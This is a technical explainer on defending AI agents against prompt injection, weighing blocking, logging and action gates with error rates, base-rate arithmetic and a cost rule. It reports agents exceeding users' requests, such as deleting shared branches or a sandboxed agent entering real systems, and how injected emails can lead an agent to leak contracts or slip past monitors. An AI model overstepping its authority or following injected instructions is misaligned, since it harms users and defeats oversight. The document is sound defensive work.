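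Anthropic tested other inputs to the classifier on actions in which Claude had overstepped a user's request. Adding the model's prose and the tool outputs made the classifier worse. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The office assistant's file search would run at once if it only reads. The outgoing email would go to the classifier, which could block it because the user asked only for a summary. If the user had also asked the assistant to answer anything urgent, the email would be harder to judge, and the classifier would have to do so without seeing the incoming email. A false summary involves no action, so only the probe's warning could help against it.

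An agent can also delegate part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. The classifier checks the delegated task before the subagent starts, because within the subagent the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks authorised. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case an injection compromised the subagent while it was running. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.

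Auto mode doesn't use the overlap in the formula, because the model waits for the probe on every tool output and risky actions then wait for the classifier. It saves time by sending fewer actions to the slower check. It also reuses the classifier's verdict on a network address until new content, such as a web page, enters the conversation. Anthropic doesn't publish timings, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the mode may have a small impact on the latency of tool calls. An operator with a slower probe could run it alongside the model and make risky actions wait for both verdicts.

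The list of actions that need blocking has grown since the launch, which shows how hard side effects are to identify. The default rules now cover links to public sharing services when the URL contains the shared content, and commits that would leak secrets when an automated build runs them. The link looks like ordinary text and the commit looks like an ordinary edit until another system acts on them.

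Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 injection scenarios, repeated ten times each, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results. No attack succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks at all, so the test leaves little for auto mode to improve. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol say more about gating in general. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access to the machine and 5.83% of the time under Auto-review, a comparable mode in OpenAI's Codex, so the gate stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. (Auto mode's two-stage filter, its error rates and what happens after a denial belong to "When the detector is wrong or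 too slow".)

### Warning the model instead of removing the text

False alarms do little harm when the detector adds a warning instead of removing the text. If it wrongly flags a customer's complaint, the model can still read the complaint and include it in the summary. The operator doesn't have to decide how much of a week's mail to withhold because of one suspicious line. The model can also tell the user that someone tried to plant an instruction. With removal, an attacker who can add a line to a shared document can make the filter hide the whole document from the agent.

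The model still reads the injection and may follow it despite the warning. Kariyappa and Suh tried a fixed reminder to obey the more authoritative instruction. The reminder sharply reduced violations in ordinary conflicts over formatting and wording. Against an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure, the reminder helped Gemma, made almost no difference to GPT-5.3 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable.

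PIM's warnings are more specific because the monitor describes the kind of instruction to ignore. They reduced successful adaptive attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3, and by less on Claude. The monitor had detected almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, but the model complied with them despite the warning.

This is the study's most useful result for an operator choosing between a warning and removal. Withholding the text would have stopped those attacks, while a better detector wouldn't have. The attacks came in user messages, which an application can't simply delete because they also contain the user's request. It can more easily do without a tool output. User messages also carry more authority than tool outputs, so the same warning may work better on a tool output such as a stranger's email.

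The warning also has to keep working for the rest of the run, because the flagged text stays in the prompt and the agent may not get a chance to send anything until 50 steps later. Auto mode doesn't depend on the warning alone, because the classifier checks the action whether or not the model heeded the warning. An operator without such a check has more reason to remove the text. Alternatively, the operator could leave the text in place and restrict the agent to reading until a person has reviewed the flag. The agent could then still deliver the summary but couldn't send the contract out.

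### A person as the gate

Before auto mode, Claude Code relied mainly on its user to approve or block actions. In manual mode, it stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. This is slower than any check in the earlier sections because the agent has to wait for a person to respond. If it asks for approval in the evening, it may wait until morning to run a command that takes one second.

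When permission checks are this slow, people bypass them and lose the protection. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users who keep permission prompts on rarely refuse one. Anthropic reported that they approved 93% of prompts in March and 97% in August. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To find out how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.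 The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change. The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

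Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

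Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and later versions extend this to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally, according to *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People seem able to review when the question is larger and comes less often, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of single commands. Users of the office assistant would soon click through a prompt before every file search out of habit, but a prompt only before a confidential file leaves the company would be rare enough for someone to read the address.

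## When the detector is wrong or too slow

If most of a detector's flags are false alarms, reviewers stop reading them closely, as users do with routine permission prompts, and a program that acts on flags automatically mostly disrupts harmless work. If the detector doesn't return a result in time, the runtime has to proceed or stop without one.

### The cost of an error under each policy

| Policy | False positive | Miss |
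|---|---|---|
| Pre-call blocking | The user loses a tool output, or the whole task if the runtime stops the run | The model reads the injection and may act on it |
| Parallel check | The runtime discards work and starts again, or the user gets an error | The model reads the injection and may act on it |
| Action gate | The agent has to find another way, or the task fails | The harmful call executes |
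| Asynchronous logging | An analyst reads a harmless warning | The model reads the injection and may act on it |

An attack that the detector misses does the same immediate harm under blocking and logging. If the detector classifies the stranger's email as harmless, the office assistant can send the contract under either policy. Blocking prevents more harm than logging only when the detector catches the attack, so at 90% recall it can stop at most nine in ten of the attacks that would succeed under logging.

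The choice between blocking and logging matters more for false positives. Suppose an agent is summarizing the week's customer complaints, and the detector flags one because it says "please forward this to your manager today". If the system blocks the message, the summary omits the complaint, and the user may not notice. If the system only logs the detection, the summary is complete and an analyst later spends a few minutes reviewing the warning.

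### One injected output in a thousand

Suppose one tool output in 1,000 contains an injection, and the detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Over 100,000 outputs, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are real. The detector is right about 99% of harmless outputs, but there are so many of them that the remaining 1% far outnumber the attacks. In general, if p is the share of outputs that contain an injection, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

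share of flags that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

In the earlier mailbox example, about one message in 200 was planted, so 45 of the 145 flags (31%) from a detector with the same error rates were real. If only one output in 10,000 contained an injection, fewer than 1% of the detector's flags would be real.

If one output in 1,000 contains an injection, automatic blocking withholds 11 harmless outputs for every injected one. If the errors are independent, 18% of harmless runs with 20 outputs lose at least one. Losing an output may be acceptable if the runtime replaces one web page with a notice and the agent finds the same fact elsewhere. If a flag ends the run, those 18% fail. Stronger automatic responses, such as revoking the agent's access or blocking the sender's address, would be mistakes 11 times out of 12.

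If the same 1,089 warnings go to an alert queue, reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 91 hours, 83 of which are spent on false alarms. Reviewers can start with runs in which the agent sent something or changed a file after reading the flagged text, since the others are less likely to have done damage.

Reducing false positives improves the queue much more than catching the remaining attacks would. Perfect recall would raise the share of flags that are real attacks only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while keeping recall at 90% would raise it to 47%.

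### OpenAI's accuracy figures

Attacks often make up a much larger share of test sets than of real traffic, so a detector's published precision (the share of its flags that are real attacks) can be far higher than the precision an operator will get. The current benchmark for OpenAI's prompt injection check has 1,486 positive cases, which the check should flag, and only 97 negative ones. OpenAI took 949 of the positives and all the negatives from AgentDojo runs, and the other 537 positives from its own synthetic data.

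The check's default model, gpt-4.1-mini, has a precision of 99.86% at 95% recall. Most of the test cases are injections, so even a detector that flagged everything would be right 93.9% of the time. The model's precision is consistent with about 1,400 correct flags and two false alarms in 97 benign cases, a false positive rate of 2.1%. If one output in 1,000 contained an injection, the same recall and false positive rate would mean that only 4.4% of flags were correct. The false positive rate is uncertain, because two errors in 97 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 7%.

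OpenAI also reports recall at a false positive rate of 1%. One percent of the 97 harmless cases is less than one case, so this measure allows no false alarms. The default model scores 0 on it, so at least one harmless case must have received a confidence score as high as that of any attack. No threshold could exclude that case and still catch attacks. One such case is enough to produce a score of 0, even for a model that can detect injections. The default model's AUROC of 0.9865 shows that it usually scores attacks higher than harmless cases.

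The model's precision is the same at 80%, 90% and 95% recall, which suggests that it gave nearly all the attacks the same top score. If so, an operator couldn't remove these false alarms by raising the confidence threshold (0.7 in OpenAI's sample configuration) without missing most of the attacks. The larger gpt-5 catches 58% of attacks without a false alarm, but with zero errors in 97 cases, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

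In an earlier benchmark, OpenAI tested the default model on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them positive. The model detected 98.6% of the positive cases at a 1% false positive rate, which allowed five false alarms among the 500 negative cases.

The harmless cases may explain much of the difference. In one AgentDojo task, the running example in *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment accordingly. A detector could easily mistake that for an injection, because the agent changes a payment based on a document that someone else wrote. Between the two benchmarks, OpenAI also added settings to the check, so the data may not be the only cause.

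Neither benchmark replaces a test on the operator's own traffic. All the attacked AgentDojo runs in the newer benchmark use a single style of attack, so recall on other attacks may differ. In a monitor-only trial where someone reviews the flags, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% will flag about 100 of 10,000 harmless outputs, give or take 20, so a trial of that size can distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

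### Auto mode's two-stage filter

In the base-rate example, a flag raises the probability of an injection from 0.1% to about 8%. An 8% chance is a weak reason to stop a run, but it justifies a slower check that takes another second or two. Claude Code's auto mode combines fast and slow checks in this way to judge proposed actions.

The first stage answers yes or no with a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the model evaluates the same input again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic reported these error rates when it introduced auto mode in March 2026:

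| | Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release actions that the first has flagged but can't catch those the first has let through, so it lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate. It released about 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed and 11% of the overeager ones, based on the figures in the table.

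These are errors in judging actions, not in detecting injections. In the 52 overeager cases, Claude went beyond the user's request on its own initiative. An example would be deleting branches on a shared server when the user had asked only to "clean up old branches". The synthetic attempts to leak data are closer to what an injection might cause, but they still test how well actions are judged. None of the figures measures the separate probe that scans tool outputs.

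The 17% is also based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't asked Claude to overwrite the project's history.

Whether the second stage is worth the extra misses depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the first stage ran alone, only about 1% of the actions it blocked would be dangerous. Using both stages would raise that share to 17% but let through about ten more of every 100 dangerous actions.

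Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's project. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after the change by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates aren't comparable with the 17%, because the inserted attacks were deliberately malicious.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". The figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would affect about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 tool calls.

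### What happens after a denial

A false positive in auto mode usually causes one retry. When the classifier blocks an action, the runtime returns the denial to the model as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions.

If every false alarm ended the session, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call would end 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked calls. If the runtime instead returns the denials to the model, such a session has an average of 0.8 unnecessary retries.

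The limits exist for cases where retrying doesn't help. If the classifier has no information that a server belongs to the user's company, it will probably deny the second attempt for the same reason as the first. A model following an injection may also keep proposing harmful calls, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss one. At a miss rate of 5.7% per attempt, three independent attempts would have a 16% chance of at least one harmful call getting through.

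An unattended run has no user to ask, so when Anthropic introduced auto mode, the runtime ended such a run once it reached a limit. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the runtime now blocks the action and lets the run continue. A few false alarms therefore no longer end an overnight job, but an agent following an injection gets more attempts.

OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes a similar approach for developers who use its Guardrails library with the Agents SDK. By default, the library rejects a flagged tool call or output but lets the agent continue, so the agent can explain the problem to the user. A separate setting makes the library halt the run instead.

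Denying a call does little harm only if the agent can complete the task without it. In the rent task, the agent has to update the standing order, so the task fails if the classifier blocks the update. The task can still succeed if the classifier blocks a balance check.

Sharma and colleagues measured how many necessary calls a defence denies and how many unnecessary ones it allows. They weighted the unnecessary calls by harm, so an irreversible payment to a third party counts 27 times as much as an unnecessary read. They tested five defences, including auto mode, by offering each one the same kinds of call at every step of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Two defences allowed almost the same harm-weighted share of unnecessary calls, but the slightly stricter one completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks, so a stricter defence doesn't necessarily cause more tasks to fail.

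### When no verdict arrives

If a check does not return a result in time, the runtime can fail open, which lets the agent proceed, or fail closed, which stops it. Asynchronous logging avoids this choice because the agent does not wait for the detector, which can finish late or retry.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, lets a company connect an outside checker to its agents. Before each tool call, the agent sends the checker the proposed call, the user's message and the recent conversation. The checker has one second to allow or block the call. When Microsoft announced the feature in 2025, it said the agent would assume approval and continue if no response arrived in time. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) gives the same rule.

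Administrators can now choose whether the agent proceeds or stops after a timeout. Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, a guide to connecting CrowdStrike's checker, describes the setting, and Microsoft confirms it in its documentation. Under "Set error behavior", the default is "Allow the agent to respond" and the alternative is "Block the query".

A note in the same document and Microsoft's instructions for checker developers both still state that a tool call goes ahead if no decision arrives within one second. They probably describe the default or predate the setting. An administrator who chooses "Block the query" can test it by connecting a checker that waits two seconds before answering.

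The one-second limit is too short for many language-model judges. OpenAI's check with gpt-4.1-mini takes a median of 1,481 ms, so if a company used it as the outside checker, more than half of its verdicts would arrive too late. The actual share is probably much higher. If response times follow a log-normal distribution, as is commonly assumed, OpenAI's median and 95th percentile imply that only about 12% of verdicts would arrive within a second. Under the default setting, the other 88% of tool calls would execute without a verdict, and the checker could only log its verdicts afterwards, not block the calls.

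OpenAI's current check may be faster than that. The newer version of the check writes less by default, but both versions of the benchmark give the same timings, so OpenAI may not have measured them again. OpenAI reports that writing less cuts response time by 40% on average. If that holds for gpt-4.1-mini, its median would be 889 ms, and more than a third of its verdicts would still be late. The small classifiers in "What a blocking check adds to response time" would easily meet the limit.

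Missing verdicts change a detector's effective error rates. If u is the share of checks that return no verdict in time, a system that fails open stops a share r(1 − u) of attacks and f(1 − u) of harmless items. A system that fails closed also stops every item without a verdict, which adds u to both shares. The table uses the detector from the base-rate example, with recall r = 90% and false positive rate f = 1%, and assumes that late verdicts are as common for attacks as for harmless items.

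| Checks with no verdict | Fail open: attacks stopped | Fail open: harmless items stopped | Fail closed: attacks stopped | Fail closed: harmless items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 0.95% | 90.5% | 5.95% |
| 50% | 45% | 0.5% | 95% | 50.5% |
| 88% | 10.8% | 0.12% | 98.8% | 88.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Failing closed, which means blocking any item whose verdict is late, doesn't make a slow detector usable. With 88% of verdicts late, it would stop almost all harmless work. Even if the operator sets the time limit at the 95th percentile of the detector's latency, late verdicts make the share of harmless items stopped about six times as high. In Copilot Studio, each blocked call ends the whole task, because the agent stops and tells the user that their message is blocked.

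A check can also fail open without being slow. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, if a check can't run because a developer has misspelt the model's name, it returns by default that the guardrail hasn't tripped. An application that looks only at that result can't distinguish a broken check from harmless text. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode and offers a stricter setting that raises an error instead. In Copilot Studio, the outside checker can only allow or block a whole call. Pangea warns that if an administrator sets up a CrowdStrike rule to mask sensitive data, the rule only reports what it finds and the call goes ahead. An operator of any of these systems can detect such failures by recording "no verdict" separately from "harmless" and setting an alert for a rise in missing verdicts.

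### What failing closed costs in an outage

Claude Code's auto mode fails closed, meaning it denies an action if Anthropic's servers are supposed to check it but return no verdict. The tool's error reference lists ordinary problems that can therefore stop an agent, including rate limits, overloaded servers, timeouts and lost connections. In earlier versions, an expired login token made auto mode deny every action it checked until the software refreshed the token. On Amazon Bedrock, if a company's account lacks permission to use the classifier's model, every check fails until someone grants it.

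The agent can still do some work during an outage, because file reads and most edits within the project don't need the classifier. If it keeps trying other actions, auto mode stops after ten responses in a row without a verdict. An unattended run then ends with an error, but a user who is present can send another message to retry or switch to approving actions manually.

Short outages add little to total errors, whether the system fails open or closed. Suppose the detector in the base-rate example is unavailable for 0.1% of the time, or 43 minutes a month, and the 100,000 outputs arrive evenly over that month. If the system fails open, about 100 outputs pass unchecked, containing an average of 0.09 injections that the detector would have caught, compared with the ten it misses each month anyway. If the system fails closed, it withholds about 100 more harmless outputs, in addition to the 999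 false alarms. Failing open is riskier if attacks are more common during outages, for example because a flood of messages overloads the detector.

The monthly total understates the disruption from failing closed, because an outage affects every user at the same time. An outage can also delay work for much longer than it lasts. If a ten-minute outage ends an overnight run at 2 a.m. and nobody restarts it until 8 a.m., the operator loses six hours. If the runtime instead paused the agent and kept retrying the check, the operator would lose about ten minutes, and no action would execute without a verdict.

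## When to block and when to log

An operator can compare delays, false alarms and missed attacks by expressing them all in dollars per tool output. Blocking is worthwhile if the damage it prevents over and above logging is greater than the cost of the delays and false alarms.

### A rule for one tool output

The comparison needs nine quantities.

| Term | Meaning | Where a value could come from |
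|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the output contains an injection | Reviewed flags from the operator's own traffic |
| s | Chance that the model follows an injection it reads | Tests on the operator's own agent and tools |
| D | Damage if it does | What the agent's permissions allow |
| r_b | Recall of the blocking detector | Planted test messages |
| r_a | Recall of the asynchronous detector | The same messages |
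| q | Share of the damage that a late response averts | Response times and the kind of harm |
| L | Cost of the delay | Seconds of waiting and the value of a second |
| f | False positive rate of the blocking detector | Harmless outputs from the operator's own tools |
| C | Cost of wrongly withholding one output | Failed or repeated tasks |

With logging, an injection arrives with probability p and the model follows it with probability s. The detector flags a share r_a of attacks, and the response to a flag averts a share q of the damage. The expected loss per output is

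p·s·D·(1 − r_a·q)

With blocking, the attacks that the detector misses do their full damage, every output incurs the delay, and some harmless outputs never reach the model. The expected loss is

p·s·D·(1 − r_b) + L + (1 − p)·f·C

Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. The operator should block when

p·s·D·(r_b − r_a·q) > L + (1 − p)·f·C

The blocking detector prevents all the damage from an injection it flags, while the asynchronous detector prevents only the share q. But nobody waits for the asynchronous detector, so it can be slower and more thorough, and r_a may be higher than r_b. The cost C covers more than one lost document because, according to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), false positives interrupt legitimate work, reduce trust in the safeguard and add operating costs.

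Network security has an older version of this comparison. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues propose responding to an intrusion only if its potential damage is at least as great as the response cost, and otherwise just logging it. They rate a simple network probe at 2 points for damage and 5 for response cost, so it would only be logged. On data from a simulated military network, their best model achieved 96% of the possible savings under this rule, and 79% when it responded to every intrusion it detected. Those results assume that a correct response prevents all the damage (q = 1). The model also doesn't count delays to harmless traffic, since the systems they describe mostly watched traffic without holding it up.

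### Two invented cases

The inputs in this example are invented. One tool output in 10,000 contains an injection, and the model follows 5% of the injections it reads. The blocking detector has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.4%. The asynchronous detector has a recall of 0.9. The delay from blocking costs $0.015, which is 1.5 seconds of an employee's time at $36 an hour. A wrongly withheld output costs $1, or 100 seconds of the same employee's time.

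Suppose first that the office assistant can send email, a leaked contract would cost $50,000, and a late response would avert a tenth of that. Blocking then prevents an additional

0.0001 × 0.05 × $50,000 × (0.8 − 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ $0.18

of damage per output. It costs $0.015 for the delay and $0.004 for false alarms, about $0.019 in total. Blocking is clearly the better policy, and it would remain so until the possible damage fell to about $5,350.

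If the damage is only $500 and a late response averts 90% of it, as it might when the agent edits records that have backups, the term in brackets becomes 0.8 − 0.81, which is negative. The slower, better detector then prevents more damage than the blocking one, so logging would be the better choice even if delays and false alarms cost nothing. The expected damage with no detector is also only $0.0025 per output, so even a perfect blocking detector would not be worth $0.019.

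An operator can also run both detectors, blocking with the fast one and sending everything to the slow one afterwards. If the slow detector catches every attack that the fast one does, adding the fast one prevents a further p·s·D·r_b·(1 − q) of damage. This amount is never negative, but when q is 90%, it exceeds $0.019 only if the possible damage is above $47,500.

The rule leaves out the cost of reviewing alerts, which can be larger than any cost it includes. If the asynchronous detector flags 1% of harmless outputs and each flag takes five minutes to review, the reviews cost $0.03 per output at the same hourly wage. That is more than blocking costs in either case. If an operator saves this money by leaving the alerts unread, the assumption that a late response averts 90% of the damage no longer holds.

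### Putting a real detector into the rule

The recall of 0.8 is the input most likely to mislead, because a detector's recall varies greatly between tests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and on BIPIA, an older collection of injected emails, tables and code answers. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same detectors at eBay on a mixture of benchmarks. Both papers report the recall of the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, at a false positive rate of 1%. Lan and colleagues measured an average delay of 44 ms, which costs $0.0004 at the wage above. The table applies these figures to the $50,000 case.

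| Test of Prompt Guard 2 | Recall | Extra damage prevented per output | Cost of blocking per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (Liu) | 69.4% | $0.151 | $0.010 |
| τ-bench (Liu) | 57.9% | $0.122 | $0.010 |
| BIPIA (Liu) | 10.4% | $0.004 | $0.010 |
| Mixed benchmarks (Lan and colleagues) | 1.2% | −$0.020 | $0.010 |

With the same detector and damage, blocking is worthwhile on only two of the tests. The two low figures largely agree because BIPIA supplied 86% of the attacks in Lan and colleagues' mixture. For an agent that calls tools, AgentDojo and τ-bench are closer to real use, but both are simulations. Liu tested only fixed attacks and regards the detection rates as upper bounds.

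False positive rates vary just as much between detectors, from zero to over 90% on harmless tool outputs. The detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, including one that contained only the message "Password updated." In the $50,000 case, blocking is worthwhile only if the false positive rate is below about 16%, so blocking with PIGuard at its default setting would cost more than it saved.

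A detector's false positive rate is easier to predict than its recall. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. But tests on ordinary prose poorly predict the false positive rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Operators therefore have to test a detector on text in the exact form their tools return.

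Once the runtime has waited for a verdict, the delay no longer affects the decision. The operator only has to choose how confident the detector must be before the runtime withholds an output. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) derives such a threshold for filters that look for planted documents in a chatbot's sources. The filter blocks a document if its probability of being planted exceeds 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is a stated harm ratio. Here ρ would be s·D·(1 − q)/C, the damage from passing an injection that only a late response can limit, divided by the cost of withholding a harmless output. The threshold is then 0.04% in the $50,000 case and 29% in the $500 case. About 2% of the example detector's flags would be real, so the operator should withhold the output on an average flag in the first case and only log the flag in the second.

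These thresholds work only if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, which is doubtful. Lan and colleagues found that Prompt Guard 2 assigned an average attack probability of 1.1% to the attacks it missed. Kumar and Sahaym found that their own filter ranked planted documents well (AUROC 0.953) but missed 98.6% of them at the threshold it used. Of 21 published evaluations of such filters, 12 gave no false positive rate for the setting in use. An operator should therefore set the threshold by counting errors on real outputs.

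### Five kinds of agent

The next table applies the rule to five deployments. The values of D, q and L are again invented, and the other inputs are the same as before.

| Agent | D | q | L | Extra damage prevented | Cost of blocking | Deciding term | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent that can send | $50,000 | 0.1 | $0.015 | $0.178 | $0.019 | q | Block |
| Read-only summariser with human review | $20,000 | 0.9 | $0.015 | −$0.001 | $0.019 | q | Log |
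| Coding agent in a sandbox without network | $100 | 0.5 | $0.015 | $0.0002 | $0.019 | D | Log |
| Overnight batch job | $5,000 | 0.1 | $0 | $0.018 | $0.004 | L | Block |
| Voice assistant | $5,000 | 0.1 | $0.10 | $0.018 | $0.104 | L | Log, or block with a faster detector |

Blocking is the better policy for the email agent because a leaked contract can't be made secret again. Logging would be better, even with $50,000 in damage at stake, if a late response could avert more than about 80% of that damage.

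**The summariser** can do serious harm too. A false statement about an invoice could lead someone to pay the wrong account. But the harm happens only when a person acts on the summary, so a slow detector has minutes to finish. For q to be as high as 0.9, the warning has to appear beside the summary and identify the suspect message, because a reviewer can't recognise a false statement from the summary alone. The agent also has to be read-only and unable to fetch web addresses that could carry data out.

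**The coding agent** works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the operator can delete. If an injection ruins the work, the company loses an hour or two of computing and starts again. Blocking 200 outputs would cost $3.80 per run to prevent an expected loss of at most ten cents. D stays this low only while the sandbox remains isolated. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a security test in which an agent entered three real systems after a configuration error gave it internet access. The damage can also grow when code leaves the sandbox, so the operator should check the finished change before anyone merges it into a product.

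**The overnight job** has the same possible damage as the voice assistant, but nobody is waiting for it, so delay has no cost and blocking is clearly better than logging. With the usual delay cost of $0.015, blocking would be worse by a fraction of a cent. The operator can also use a slower, better detector and hold flagged documents for a person to review in the morning. With 10,000 documents and a false positive rate of 0.4%, that person would have about 40 documents to review. C falls because the job can still process them later.

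**The voice assistant** has the highest cost of delay, ten cents for 1.5 seconds in this example. The language-model judge that Lan and colleagues tested took 3.9 seconds on average, which would be far too slow here. Prompt Guard 2's 44 ms delay would cost only $0.003, and at that speed even a detector with 40% recall would be worth using. The operator can block with a fast, mediocre classifier, send a copy of the input to the slower judge, and put an action gate on anything the caller can't reverse, such as an order.

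### The case for logging first

Several vendors advise operators to start by logging. Datadog's product for checking agents has a monitor-only mode, and *Protect agentic AI applications with Datadog AI Guard* (Bordeau, Mola and George) suggests that customers use it to review false positives and adjust their policies before they turn on blocking. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) describes the same use for Bedrock's detect mode. The practice comes from network security, where Trend Micro recommends running a new intrusion prevention rule in detect mode first to avoid accidentally blocking normal traffic.

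The best argument for this order is that the operator can't look up f, because it depends on the format of the tools' output and on how the operator has set up the detector. In Liu's tests, a detector called Sheltron flagged 85.6% of τ-bench's harmless outputs when they were given the generic label "other", and 4.4% when the label was "tool_result". If blocking had been on from the start, that one wrong setting would have stopped nearly every task, while in a trial it would only have added false alarms to a log.

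After the trial, the operator can block the outputs with the highest scores and keep logging the rest, then lower the threshold as reviewed flags justify it. Sending only uncertain cases to a better judge may not save much time. The systems that Lan and colleagues tested had to send over 91% of inputs to the judge to miss no more than 1% of attacks, and they still wrongly blocked more than 40% of harmless inputs. Lan and colleagues used a test set that was 88% attacks and set the judge to be very cautious, so results should be better on ordinary traffic. Still, the operator should measure how many cases the judge would receive before relying on this approach to keep delays short.

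A trial leaves the agent unprotected while it lasts. In the $50,000 case, a trial of 10,000 outputs would contain one injection on average, with a 5% chance that the model follows it. Going without blocking for that long costs an expected $1,600. But the operator may not need a trial that long. Blocking is worthwhile in the $50,000 case at any false positive rate below 16%, and one or two false alarms in 300 outputs would be enough to show that the rate is well below that. The operator would need thousands of outputs for the overnight job, because the limit there is about 1.8%.

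An operator can also measure false positives before the agent runs. Liu obtained harmless outputs by replaying the benchmarks' tool calls without a language model. A company could similarly pass last month's mail through the detector and have someone review what it flags. Any injections in the mail would have no effect because no model reads it.

During a live trial, the operator can withhold permission for risky actions. For example, the office assistant could be allowed to read mail and draft replies but not send them. Datadog's product lets a customer block a particular tool even when the detector judges the call safe. Restricting the agent's actions doesn't distort the measured false positive rate, because the detector still checks the same mail. The agent's limited access also keeps D small, so logging is the right policy for the trial under the rule. The operator should turn on blocking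 before giving the agent permission to send.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, supports a similar order. It recommends phased deployment, in which an agent's access and autonomy increase step by step. But the agencies are stricter than the vendors about defaults. They recommend filters for prompt injection and want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. An agent in a monitor-only trial would continue in such cases, which is hard to reconcile with that advice unless its permissions are very limited.

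A trial shows little about recall. If 10,000 outputs contain a single injection, the operator learns only whether the detector caught that one. To estimate r_b, the operator has to plant test messages in the agent's mailbox and web pages.

### Recording what the detector blocks

Operators who block outputs still need to log them. Users can't report a false alarm if they never learn that the message existed, so without a log the operator may not find out about it.

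Blocked attacks can also help investigators find attacks that got through. If the detector stops three messages from one sender, an investigator can look for a fourth that it missed. The agencies recommend prioritizing the review of cases that triggered a guardrail. Assaraf counts a block as successful only if the action had no outside effect and left a complete record of the attempt. The record should contain the original text, the score, the detector's version and what the runtime did, and it should be stored where other agents won't read it as ordinary input. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents should have no write access to logs. Otherwise, a successful injection could erase the evidence.

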